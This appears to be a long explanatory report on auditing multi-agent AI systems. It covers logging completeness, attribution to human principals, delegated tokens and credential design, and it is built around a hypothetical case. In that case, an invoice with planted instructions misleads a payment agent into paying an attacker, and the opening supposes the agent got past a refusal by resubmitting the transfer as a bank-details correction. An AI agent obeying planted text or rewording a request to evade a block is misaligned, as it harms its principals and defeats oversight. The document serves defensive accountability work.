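A log can mislead even when every entry is accurate, as with the blocked email in Nian and colleagues' example. Suppose the company's software first refused Payer's transfer because the account was not on the supplier's file, and Payer then resubmitted it as a "correction to bank details" and succeeded. A log of completed payments would show one ordinary transfer. A log that included the refusal would show an investigator that the software had caught the problem and that Payer got round it.

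Even without an attacker, the program may pay the supplier twice if the bank's reply to the first request gets lost and the program retries. A log that merges both attempts into one successful payment would hide the likely cause. A log that omits Omar's approval would make a payment he approved look unauthorised.

Lifecycle phase coverage doesn't fully solve this, because a stage missing from the log may not have happened or may not have been recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to mark explicitly when each stage begins and ends, but they leave the problem open. For approvals, a company could partly solve the problem by recording "no approval required" whenever its rules don't call for one, so that a blank would indicate a fault in the log.

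### When one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

For some questions, a single gap outweighs any amount of other detail. Nian and colleagues' proposition that one missing field can make a rule undecidable, however many events the log contains, rests on comparing two sets. F_π is the set of fields that a rule π requires, and F̂(s; L) is the set of fields that the record L preserves about a step s. They count a rule as decidable only if

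F_π ⊆ ∪ F̂(s; L),

where the union runs over every step that could bear on the rule. A required field that appears in none of those steps breaks the inclusion.

Suppose the company requires whoever approves a payment to see the destination account. To check compliance, an investigator needs the account number, the approver's decision and what the approver's screen displayed. The payment record contains the account number, and the approval record contains Omar's decision. If neither includes what the screen displayed, an investigator can't tell from the log whether Omar followed the rule, even with ten thousand more payment records containing the same fields. The record above includes the display, which shows a clear violation.

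The proposition is slightly too strong, because an auditor can prove some violations with fewer fields than it takes to prove full compliance. If the log reliably showed that nobody had approved the payment, the company would have broken the rule whatever any screen displayed. To show that a payment complied, an auditor would need every field. The result also covers only the record itself. An investigator might add new evidence to the record by finding an old copy of the approval software and working out what Omar's screen displayed.

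### The Aegis test

Yuan and colleagues built Aegis, which checks tool calls before they run and records the results. It adds a hook to the program that runs the agent. When the model requests a tool, the hook pauses the program and sends the call to a gateway. The gateway extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 attack patterns and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review with the full arguments on screen. A screen like this would have shown Omar the account number.

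Their test had three parts:

- **Attacks:** Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues compiled from known techniques, including malicious database commands and planted instructions.
- **Ordinary calls:** it wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack.
- **Delay:** over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. One call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds.

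Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks, but Yuan and colleagues don't report running the attacks on each of them. Nian and colleagues cite these results as evidence that auditable agents are practical. They write that Aegis blocked the attacks "across 14 supported agent frameworks", which could be misread as a report of tests on all 14. The two groups share members, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tools.

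Aegis's perfect score on the 48 test attacks is weak evidence that it would catch new ones, because it looks for known patterns and the test set consists of known techniques. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of what agents face, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Payer's transfer might well have passed the pattern check, since a criminal's account number looks like any other. To stop it, the company would have needed a rule that holds payments to new accounts for a person to review.

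The delay figure is more convincing, though it comes from a local installation and would probably rise if the gateway ran elsewhere. It also excludes the time a person takes to decide, which Aegis limits to five minutes. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 calls for another system that checks each call and signs a record of the decision. The two set-ups differ, so the numbers don't show which design is faster, but both delays are short compared with the second or more that a model typically takes to reply. Writing the record itself can take very little time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts similar checks into an operating system, measured 0.73 microseconds per record.

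None of these tests measured whether the logs were complete. Yuan and colleagues measured blocked attacks, false alarms and delays, but not what share of the agent's actions was logged or how accurately. Aegis also misses any call an agent makes outside the program with the hook, and it records more about the agent that made a call than about the chain of requests that led to it.

### Keeping the log to a manageable size

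Storage is a bigger obstacle than delay. Each request to the model repeats the conversation so far, so a log that saves every request in full stores the same text many times. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 words, the requests contain 1,275,000 words, of which only 50,000 are new. A company could cut the text in the log by about 96%, without losing any content, by storing each new piece of text once and noting which pieces every request included.

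Engineers often keep only a random sample of traces, which is fine for finding slow software but discards evidence needed for accountability. A 10% sample would have a 90% chance of losing Dana's case. It would be safer to wait until a task ends before deciding whether to keep its trace, and to keep the whole trace if the task moved money or changed an important record. That would preserve the record of Reader opening the invoice along with the record of the transfer. But if Reader had saved the account number to memory in one task and Payer had used it in another, the first task's trace could still be lost.

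Nian and colleagues suggest choosing which fields to log based on the rules an auditor will need to check. They also mention redaction, encryption and replacing sensitive text with a hash, a short code computed from the text. A hash of the account number would let an investigator check whether the number matched the supplier's usual account without exposing it to everyone who can read the log. Someone could work out an account number from an ordinary hash by trying every possibility, so the company would have to compute the hash with a secret key. Nian and colleagues concede that they haven't established which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit, or how to reconcile detailed records with privacy laws that limit the data organisations can hold.

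Default settings may determine what is recorded before anyone considers the choice. In an earlier version of its agent conventions, OpenTelemetry made the system instructions, the operator's text telling an agent how to behave, an "opt-in" field. A company that never switched it on would have a trace of Payer's transfer but no copy of the instructions Payer was running under. The company should check whether its software also omits tool arguments by default, because those contain the account number.

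## For whom did it act?

The record of Payer's transfer can have all eight fields filled in and still not mention Dana. It names Payer, which sent the money, and Omar, who approved it. To find out for whom Payer acted, an investigator has to trace the authority for the payment back to whoever had the right to grant it.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

The five layers of principals that Surapani and colleagues distinguish fit Dana's case as follows:

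| Layer | In Dana's case | Part in the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | Dana | Asks for the task and so sets its limits |
| Operator | The company | Sets the rules and supplies the "svc-finance" credential |
| Orchestrator | Ledger | Interprets the request and divides it up |
| Sub-agent | Reader and Payer | Carry out the parts |
| Tool endpoint | The mailbox and the bank's payment service | Supply the invoice and move the money |

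The authority comes from the first two layers. Dana's job entitles her to request supplier payments, and the company owns the money. The agents have only the authority that Dana and the company pass on to them. An action must fall within the authority of both, because a user may ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator may install tools that a particular user has no right to use.

Omar is harder to place in the table. Surapani and colleagues' first layer includes anyone whose role constrains the work, which would put him there with Dana, even though he never asked for anything.

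The layers show the order in which authority should pass, but the actual path often branches or merges. In Dana's case, it branches when Ledger divides the task between Reader and Payer, and merges at the payment, which needs both Ledger's hand-over and Omar's approval. In other systems, agents also pass work sideways to each other.

Besanson gives two rules for actions that depend on several people. Under "all-of", all of them must have authorised the action, as when a purchase needs a requester, a manager and a budget holder. Under "any-of", one is enough, as when any senior clinician can authorise an exception in an emergency. All-of applies unless a designer explicitly declares any-of. Dana's company presumably wants all-of, so a record that names only Omar is incomplete, though it does give an investigator someone to contact.

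Besanson also turns the principle that authority should narrow with each delegation into a formula, in which the authority left after *k* hand-overs is whatever every principal in the chain may do:

auth_k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(p_k)

Suppose Dana may request payments of up to £50,000 and Payer may send up to £100,000. Payer's limit is £50,000 when it acts for Dana, but £10,000 when it acts for a colleague who may request only that much. An investigator who doesn't know whom Payer acted for therefore can't tell whether it had the authority to send £48,200.

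### The attribution gap

The attribution gap, in which a call has a valid credential but no traceable human request behind it, can arise even if nobody makes a mistake. Ledger summarises Dana's request when it instructs Payer, and nothing the bank then receives from Payer contains Dana's name.

Surapani and colleagues found the same pattern in the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud. Every call runs under a role that the platform can verify, but the role doesn't represent the person the agent is acting for. They write that Google's and Microsoft's services work in much the same way. They read documentation and did not audit live systems, and some customers may well add the person's name to their own logs. They propose testing whether a company's system traces an action to a named person automatically or someone has to piece the trace together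 by hand.

The survey they cite to show how common the gap is uses a looser measure than tracing actions to a human sponsor. Strata (2026), the identity software company that paid for the survey, also writes "human sponsor" on its website. But the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the industry body that ran it, reports in its press release that 28% "can reliably trace agent actions to a human or system across all environments". Dana's company might honestly say yes to that, because it can trace the payment to "svc-finance". The share that can always find a person could therefore be well below 28%.

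The other answers make the picture less bleak. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the full split:

| Can the organisation trace agent actions to a human or system? | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, in all environments | 28% |
| Only in some environments | 46% |
| No | 9% |
| Unsure | 16% |

Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. The 46% weaken that inference, as does the fact that the survey counted organisations rather than deployments.

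The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is based on an online survey of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and nothing suggests that this one was random. Strata, which sells products that address the problem, helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. The report found that only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, so some respondents may have been describing pilots or plans. The survey is reasonable evidence that tracing is often patchy, but it doesn't measure how many agent actions lack a human behind them.

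Having tracing software doesn't seem to be enough either. In the same survey, 45% said they had end-to-end session tracing, but only 28% could trace actions everywhere.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of attribution. For each action *s*, they write ρ(s) for the true chain of responsibility, from whoever carried out the action (the executor) to whoever started the work. For the payment, ρ(s) is Payer, Ledger, Dana. They write ρ̂(s) for the part of this chain that an investigator can recover from the record, starting at the executor and stopping at the first missing link.

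Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions with a fully recovered chain:

AC = actions where ρ̂(s) is as long as ρ(s) ÷ all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average length of ρ̂(s) over the same actions.

Suppose the log loses its records of the two handovers and has no shared task identifier. The table leaves out the company, whose role is the same throughout, and treats Omar's approval as his own act.

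| Event | Full chain | Principals recovered without the hand-over records |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger hands the reading to Reader | Ledger, Dana | 0 |
| Reader opens the invoice | Reader, Ledger, Dana | 1 |
| Ledger hands the payment to Payer | Ledger, Dana | 0 |
| Payer asks for approval | Payer, Ledger, Dana | 1 |
| Omar approves | Omar | 1 |
| Payer sends the money | Payer, Ledger, Dana | 1 |

With every record present, AC is 6/6 and ACD is 14/6, or about 2.3. Without the hand-over records, AC falls to 1/6, or about 0.17, and ACD to 4/6, or about 0.67. The log still contains four of the six events, but what Reader and Payer did can be traced no further than the sub-agent. Omar is the only person left in the record, so a hurried investigator might conclude that the payment was his idea.

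A company could guard against this by writing the name of the person who started the task into every record. Payer's entry would then include "for Dana" even if the hand-over were lost. The measure would not count this, because it stops counting at the missing Ledger, but most investigators would be glad to have the name. They would still have to find out where Payer got it, because if Payer copied it from a message, the entry is only as reliable as that message.

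Chain depth also needs careful interpretation, because an agent system that recovers five links of a ten-link chain scores higher than one that recovers all three links of a three-link chain. Nian and colleagues sensibly use chain depth only for diagnosis and leave it out of their test of whether a system is auditable. When several agents jointly produce an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with the relevant part of the network of interactions, which suits cases like Omar's better.

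### Agents without an obvious user

The calculation assumes that each action has a true chain ending in a known person. Many agents don't work that way.

Suppose Ledger pays approved invoices every Friday at 6 a.m. No one requests each run, so if the log gives a timer as the origin, an investigator can't trace the run to a person. The authority comes from whoever set up the schedule. The record of each run should therefore refer to the decision to schedule it, including who made that decision, what it covered and when someone last reviewed it.

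An event trigger can be more misleading than a timer. If Ledger starts work whenever an invoice arrives by email, whoever sends the email triggers the run. In Dana's case that would be the attacker, who had no authority. The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to tie each action to the "initiating human/system" could, if read literally, lead a company to record the attacker as the initiator and leave out the employee who set up the rule. The log needs separate fields for what started the run and whose authority it used.

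Shared agents pose the opposite problem of too many possible users. If twelve clerks use Ledger and all its payments go out under "svc-finance", the credential narrows the search to twelve people at best. The company has to attach the clerk's identity to each request when it arrives, since the credential can't be used to recover that identity later. Even that may not be enough if Ledger combines two clerks' invoices into one transfer, which then has two origins. It also fails if Ledger keeps a shared memory and uses a note from one clerk's task in another clerk's task.

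People and agents may also share accounts. In another survey, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Aembit, which sells identity tools for software, commissioned the survey. If Dana's company were one of the 68%, an entry under Dana's name might not show whether Dana or an agent made the payment.

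Some agents keep working after the session that authorised them has ended. Surapani and colleagues call the problem authorisation decay, in which a permission that was valid when the work began becomes stale when the task finishes, the user changes her mind or the data becomes more sensitive. This can happen before the agent's token expires. In one of their proposed tests, a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail, but queries made before the withdrawal should still count as authorised.

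The same can happen with a payment. If Dana had cancelled her request at 14:30, Payer's transfer two minutes later would still have a complete chain back to her and an attribution completeness of 1, even though she no longer wanted it. The record therefore has to show where the authority came from and whether it was still in force when the agent acted.

Agents may also outlast the people responsible for them. A January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey with 418 responses, funded by Token Security, found weak controls for retiring agents. The Alliance calls agents that persist beyond their intended use and keep their permissions and credentials "retirement debt", according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

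The registry should record the dates when each owner was responsible for the agent. If the clerk who set up the Friday run left in March and the company just replaced her name with her successor's, an investigator looking into a February payment would question someone who had nothing to do with it. It would be safer still to suspend the agent when its owner leaves and restart it only when someone agrees to take over. Surapani and colleagues also distinguish suspending and retiring an agent from deleting it, so that its records survive.

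### What a named sponsor can and can't do

One common remedy is to give every agent a human sponsor. "Sponsor" has two meanings, which helps explain the confusion over the survey. Surapani and colleagues often use it for the person whose task the agent is doing. In a company's registry, it more naturally means the person accountable for the agent's existence and permissions. Dana is the sponsor in the first sense, and the head of finance might be in the second.

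A registered sponsor gives an investigator someone to contact, who should know what the agent is for and be able to have it stopped. The sponsor is also responsible for the Friday run, which nobody asked for, and notices when the agent no longer has a purpose.

But the sponsor's name doesn't show who requested a particular payment. The head of finance may never have heard of this supplier, and if she sponsors 200 agents, she may not remember Payer either. A company that records only sponsors could report that it traces every action to a human and still not know for whom any of its agents acted. It might also blame the sponsor because hers is the only name it has. Her being in the record doesn't settle whether she is legally liable.

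Sponsorship also depends on registration. Surapani and colleagues call unregistered agents "shadow agents" and warn that heavy rules encourage employees to create them. If Dana had to wait six weeks for approval, she might run an agent under her own password instead. The January 2026 survey suggests that unregistered agents are common. The Cloud Security Alliance's headline figure is that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems.

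### The view from outside

So far the investigator has worked for the company and had access to its registry and logs. An outsider usually can't see either. The real supplier in Dana's case knows only that its invoice is unpaid. The bank sees "svc-finance" and can at least identify the customer the account belongs to. Someone who receives a harmful message from an unknown agent may not know which organisation to ask.

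In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed agent identifiers, which would show an outsider whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one. To make a complaint, an outsider mainly needs to know who operates the agent, how to reach them and which reference to quote so that the operator can find the right records. The identifier needn't reveal everything the company knows. Similarly, a vehicle's number plate gives the authorities somewhere to start without telling a passer-by who was driving.

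The identifier also has to lead to someone who can answer, so traceable identity requires more than authentication. If an operator never registered its agent, an outsider could confirm that the agent's identifier is genuine and still have nobody to contact.

Establishing whom an agent acted for raises problems across organisations that don't arise within one company's registry. Surapani and colleagues ask who may vouch for an agent's role and how quickly partners learn that an earlier claim is no longer valid. Each organisation might also check only the party it deals with directly. Suppose Ledger hired another company's agent to verify invoices, and that agent queried a database. The database's owner could identify the verification company without learning of Dana.

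A criminal has no reason to attach an honest identifier, so a voluntary scheme would mostly identify operators who were willing to be found. The scheme would be more useful if banks and other services refused high-risk requests that lacked an identifier, but much of the work would fall to those services. Surapani and colleagues point out that the companies running the tools have to build the checks, while others benefit from the accountability. They compare this to the split that slowed the adoption of email authentication.

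### Privacy and anonymity

The strongest reason for caution is that a trail detailed enough to identify Dana could also be used to monitor her. A complete trail may reveal what employees asked their agents to do, and it can include information about people who never used an agent. Surapani and colleagues give health records, legal advice and financial details as examples. They warn that handing such a trail to an auditor or partner could itself break the privacy rules the audit was meant to check.

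Outside the workplace, mandatory identifiers could also take away anonymity that people have now. Someone can read about an illness or look up how to report an employer without giving every website their name. If an agent doing the same reading had to identify its user, people would have to choose between using an agent and keeping their privacy.

One reply is to give the bank a code that only Dana's company can match to her. The company would reveal her identity when an investigation justified it. This would keep Dana's identity from the bank, though not from her employer. A breach of the company's matching list would expose everyone on it.

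Cryptography might reveal even less. Surapani and colleagues discuss proofs that some legitimate person authorised an action without showing which person. Such a proof could satisfy the bank at the time of payment, but an investigator would later need a way to identify Dana. The methods are also harder to apply to long chains in which several organisations each vouch for one step. An observer might combine their proofs to work out the information they were meant to hide. Surapani and colleagues say that nobody has yet standardised a safe way to combine such proofs, and that privacy law doesn't specify the minimum information an accountable agent must leave behind.

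Naming only the operator is a simpler compromise, and it works well for a company with hundreds of employees. It doesn't work for someone who runs an agent on a laptop at home, because naming the operator also names the user. For those agents, how much identification is required would have to depend on what the agent is doing. A bank has good reason to demand a name before it moves £48,200, but a website that anyone can read anonymously has little reason to demand one from an agent that only reads its pages.

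## Which credentials did it use?

The bank's log shows that the bank accepted the credential "svc-finance" for the £48,200 transfer. How much this reveals about who was behind the payment depends on how the company issued the credential. If the company had issued it differently, the log could have identified Dana, Payer or both.

### One payment, four log entries

The table compares four ways in which the company could have connected Payer to the bank. The payment is the same each time.

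| Credential Payer uses | Name in the bank's log | What the investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | svc-finance | Which agent or person used it, and for whom |
| Dana's own credential | Dana | Whether Dana or a program acting as Dana sent the payment |
| Payer's own credential | Payer | For whom Payer acted |
| A delegated token that names both | Dana, with Payer acting for her | Whether Dana wanted this payment to go to this account |

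If "svc-finance" relies on a static key, meaning a fixed string that works for whoever presents it, the bank can't distinguish Payer from any other program with a copy. The investigator would have to list every program and person that could read the key, and find out what the key permitted on the day of the payment, which may differ from what it permits today. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent's access can grow without any change to its code, for example when an agent approved to read a calendar is later able to use email or make payments. The company therefore needs a dated record of changes to permissions, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend.

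Dana's own credential would produce the most misleading entry, because it names a real person who didn't send the payment. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) calls this arrangement impersonation. The agent receives some or all of the user's rights, and a service that accepts the credential can't tell the agent from the user. In delegation, by contrast, the agent keeps its own identity and openly acts for the user.

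If Payer used its own credential, the log would show Payer's name. The investigator could then rule out other agents, but if twelve clerks use Payer, she couldn't rule out any of them. Only the delegated token gives the bank the names of both Payer and the clerk. To issue one, the company first has to give Payer its own identity.

### How a program gets a short-lived identity

A permanent key in Payer's configuration would give it an identity, but it would also be one more secret to steal. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying workloads (running programs), avoids this by issuing identities that soon expire. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, software that implements the standards, does so. SPIRE puts a helper program on each machine. Its developers call the helper an "agent", but it contains no AI model. For Payer, the process would work like this:

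1. An administrator registers Payer with the SPIRE server. The entry pairs an identity, such as "spiffe://company.example/payer", with properties the program must have, such as the user account it runs under.
2. The helper on Payer's machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it typically sends an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
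3. The server gives the helper an identity and the registration entries that apply to that machine. The helper then obtains certificates for the programs in those entries.
4. Payer asks the helper for its identity.
5. The helper gets Payer's process number from the operating system, looks up the program's properties and compares them with the entries.
6. If they match an entry, the helper gives Payer the certificate for that identity and its private key.

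Payer doesn't need a password because the helper relies on what the operating system reports about it. The short lifetime limits the damage from theft. According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, someone who steals a program's key can impersonate that program only until the key expires. SPIFFE can also supply the identity as a token but recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it.

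SPIRE checks a process, which may not match what a company thinks of as an agent. If Ledger, Reader and Payer are three sets of instructions running inside one process, all three get the same identity. To tell them apart in the bank's log, the company would have to run them as separate processes.

### How token exchange records a hand-over

Payer's certificate doesn't show that it is working for Dana. OAuth, a widely used framework for giving programs limited access to services, can supply that link. An authorisation server issues tokens, and a program presents a token to the service it wants to use. Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another and have the server note who is acting for whom. In Dana's case, it could work as follows:

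1. Dana signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues Ledger a token with Dana as its subject.
2. Ledger returns this token to the server with a second token that proves Ledger's own identity. The server checks both and issues a token with Dana as the subject and Ledger as the actor.
3. Ledger passes the new token to Payer along with the payment task.
4. Payer sends it to the server with a token that proves Payer's identity, and names the bank as the service it wants to use.
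5. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, and issues a token for the bank.
6. Payer presents that token to the bank with the payment.

The contents of the final token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "exp": 1781102160,
  "jti": "7f3a-91c2",
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
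    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/payer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/ledger"
    }
  }
}
```

The first four fields give the issuer, the service the token is for, the expiry time (14:36 UTC, about four minutes after the payment) and the token's identifier. "Scope" is the permission, and the outer "sub" is the subject, Dana. The outer "act" names the current actor, Payer, and the "act" inside it names the earlier actor, Ledger. A longer chain would have more nested "act" fields, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

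If Payer left out its own identity token in step 4, it would receive an impersonation token that named only Dana. An investigator therefore can't assume that a company using token exchange has a record of its agents.

Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". The bank could refuse the payment because Payer isn't allowed to act for Dana, but not because Ledger appears in the history. In an audit, an investigator can still use the entry for Ledger to see whose records to read next. If a payroll agent also passes work to Payer, that entry may be the only field in the bank's log that shows whether the payment came through Ledger or the payroll agent.

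The history has several limits as evidence:

- It gives identities only, so it doesn't show when Ledger handed over the work or what limits it set.
- It has no place for Omar, who approved the payment but neither started the task nor passed it on.
- If the same agent exchanges a token twice, it may appear twice, and the standard doesn't explain how to treat the repetition.
- The authorisation server signs the token as a whole, but the individual actors don't sign their steps.

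*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unreviewed note from February 2026, argues that a validly signed token can contain a false history because of the missing signatures. It suggests checking the token against a separate record of hand-overs.

Cancelling Dana's original token may not cancel Payer's, because an exchange doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. If Dana withdrew her permission after step 5, the bank might still accept the payment until 14:36. A company can build its own way to pass on cancellations, but the standard doesn't require one.

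The bank would also have to trust the company's authorisation server. Jones and colleagues leave the parties to decide how to establish that trust. They advise putting as little personal data as possible in a token, which may mean replacing the user's name with a pseudonym.

### Tokens that can only become narrower

In token exchange, the authorisation server decides whether each new token carries less authority than the last. A broad permission such as "payments:send" would cover both the legitimate payment and the misdirected one. Surapani and colleagues point to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can add details of a specific transaction. A token that named the supplier's usual account would have let the bank reject the transfer. But if the company had filled in that detail from Reader's output, the token would have authorised payment to the wrong account.

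A macaroon is a token that any holder can narrow by adding restrictions, called caveats, which no holder can remove. Suppose the company's payment gateway creates a macaroon from an identifier *id* and a secret key *K*, using HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key.

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

A holder who adds caveat *c* uses the current code as the key for the next one:

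sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the caveats and only the latest code. Ledger might add c₁, "only this supplier", and c₂, "only the account on file", before it gives the macaroon to Payer. Payer would need s₁ to remove c₂, but it can't work out s₁ from s₂. When Payer presents the macaroon, the gateway recalculates the codes from *K*. It rejects the request if the final code doesn't match or the payment breaks a caveat.

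Only a service that holds *K* can check a macaroon this way, and it could also forge one. Biscuit, another token format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each block of restrictions includes the public key that verifies the next block, so any service with the issuer's public key can check the whole token without being able to create one.

Both formats work only if the service can interpret the restrictions. A bank that doesn't have the company's supplier file can't enforce "only the account on file", so the gateway is a better place to check it. Neither format necessarily identifies who added a restriction, because any holder can add one. An investigator could prove that Payer's authority excluded new accounts but might not be able to prove that Ledger had imposed the limit.

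### Chains in which every agent signs

The agents could sign each hand-over to show who made it. Ledger would sign a statement that it was giving Payer a particular task under Dana's grant, and include a hash of that grant. Payer would sign its payment order and include a hash of Ledger's statement. Anyone with the agents' public keys could then check each step. If someone replaced Ledger's statement, its hash would no longer match the one in Payer's order.

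Surapani and colleagues review the Agent Identity Protocol, which combines this idea with narrowing, so that each hand-over carries both a limited permission and evidence of where it came from. They describe it as an early proposal that depends on shared vocabularies, fast checking and adoption by the services that run the tools. As with signed instructions, a hand-over with a valid signature could still contain the wrong account number.

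*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) starts earlier, with the user's request. It proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in, with credentials specific to agents. According to Surapani and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that delegation should be authenticated, authorised and auditable, and that systems should translate permissions stated in ordinary language into access settings that a person can review. Dana's request might become a rule that allowed payments to one supplier, for approved invoices, to the account on file, and she could check the rule before Ledger started. This would have prevented the loss only if the rule included the account, which Dana never mentioned.

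The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has yet to settle on a format for agents. Token exchange itself has been a Proposed Standard since January 2020. The newer proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after about six months unless their authors renew them:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to preserve and check a delegation path. The options differ partly in whether a token discloses the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. The version of 15 June expires on 17 December 2026. Prasad and colleagues had labelled an April version for a different IETF working group.
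- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one structure for the "act" field across several types of token. The version of 30 April expires on 1 November 2026. A March copy of *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* also includes a field that classifies the type of actor, and rules for tying keys to current and earlier actors.

Both drafts are intended to become standards, but neither was one in those versions, and their file names show that they are individual submissions. Surapani and colleagues cite a third draft, on authentication and authorisation for AI agents, which treats agents as workloads and stresses preserving the user's context for audit. A company that wants delegated tokens now could start with the existing "act" field, though it may have to change the details later.

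### Where the chain breaks

When agents share a key, a signature made with it doesn't show which of them signed. If Reader and Payer shared a key, a compromised Reader could send a payment that looked like Payer's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can also steal keys that organisations share between agents, leave unchanged for long periods or protect poorly.

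A chain can also leave out a tool that sits between the agent and the service. Suppose Payer reaches the bank through a Model Context Protocol server, a program that offers the payment tool to agents. If that server forwards Payer's token unchanged, the bank's log will show Payer as the caller and omit the server. A payment that the server altered or initiated itself would also appear to come from Payer. The protocol's authorisation rules prohibit this, but an investigator can't assume that every server follows them.

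The server should exchange the token for one of its own. The new token would identify the server as the current actor, with Payer and Ledger listed as earlier actors. The bank should also reject any token whose "aud" field names another service, such as the tool server.

Cached permissions can leave the chain complete but out of date. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company's customer support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on its earlier permission checks, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

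A log of those actions might show "allowed" beside each one, although the system had made the decision hours or weeks earlier. The log therefore needs to record when each check and each action happened. An investigator could then see that a payment at 14:32 relied on a decision made at 09:00, and ask what had changed in between.

Finally, the bank might receive the full chain but log only the current actor. Its log would then show "Payer", even though the token also named Dana and Ledger. Surapani and colleagues note that checks at the receiving service often identify only the credential holder, and the bank's log would have the same gap. The company can protect itself by having its authorisation server record every token it issues, but it then needs a way to match those records to the bank's entries.

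### Logging a token without storing the secret

A token's identifier can provide that match. The "jti" field in the example contains a value that is unique to that token and can't be used by itself to make a payment. If the bank and the authorisation server both log "7f3a-91c2", an investigator can go from the bank's entry to the server's record of who requested the token and when. The field is optional, so the company has to configure its server to include it.

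The server should also log the identifiers of the tokens it received in each exchange. Otherwise, the investigator could identify Payer's final token but not trace it back through Ledger's token to Dana's sign-in.

Some tokens are long random strings with no readable fields, so the company and the bank could log a hash of the token instead. An ordinary hash wasn't safe for the supplier's account number, but it is safe here because a long random string has too many possible values for anyone to guess. For signed tokens like the one above, a service can log the readable fields and leave out the signature. The logged fields show the names and limits but won't work as a credential.

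The signature also proves that the company's server issued the token, so without it an investigator has to trust that the service copied the fields accurately. For large payments, the company could store an encrypted copy of the complete token that only investigators can access, and keep the public key needed to check it. Once the token has expired, a leaked copy is much less dangerous, though it still contains personal data.

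### Proof that a key was used and proof that a person agreed

People use "non-repudiation" both for proof that a particular key signed a message and for proof that a person wanted what the message ordered. How much an investigator can conclude from a signature depends on which of these it proves.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests so that websites can check where they came from. Suppose Payer likewise signed each payment order with its own key. Months later, the bank could prove that this key had signed an order for £48,200 to the new account. The company couldn't credibly claim that the bank had invented or altered the order, but it could still claim that a thief had used the key or that something had misled Payer.

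The signature would prove even less about Dana. Her sign-in shows that she authenticated, not that she wanted this payment.

Omar's approval comes closest to evidence of intent, and a signature could strengthen it. If he had signed with a key on his phone, it would be hard to dispute that the approval of a £48,200 payment to that supplier came from that phone. He could still fairly say that he never approved the account number, because it wasn't on his screen. To commit him to the account, the company would have to show him the number and include it in the text he signs.

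Even then, the software could show Omar one account and ask his phone to sign an approval for another. The phone should therefore display the details itself, from the same text it is about to sign. His signature would then prove that he agreed to the payment and had the chance to see the account number, but not that he read it.

### Why a stolen credential leaves a normal-looking log

If a thief copies Payer's key and uses it to send a £48,200 payment request directly to the bank, the bank will find the key valid and log "Payer". It would log the same name if Payer had paid a genuine invoice, or if planted text had misled Payer, as in Dana's case. The entry correctly identifies the credential in all three cases, but a reader can't tell from it which case occurred.

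Automatic monitoring may not help much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that detection software usually learns what is normal for each identity, so a thief using a trusted identity may go unnoticed until something clearly abnormal happens. Comparing the company's gateway records with the bank's is more promising. If the gateway has no call matching the bank's entry, someone may have used the key from elsewhere. If the gateway did record the call, Payer probably made it, and the investigator should look at what Payer had read.

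A short key lifetime reduces the number of actions in doubt. Suppose Payer makes 20 payments per eight-hour working day. If a stolen key was valid for 250 working days and nobody knows when the theft happened, 5,000 payments are suspect. If the key was valid for one hour, only two or three are. The lower figure assumes that the thief no longer controls Payer's machine, since a thief who does can keep requesting new keys.

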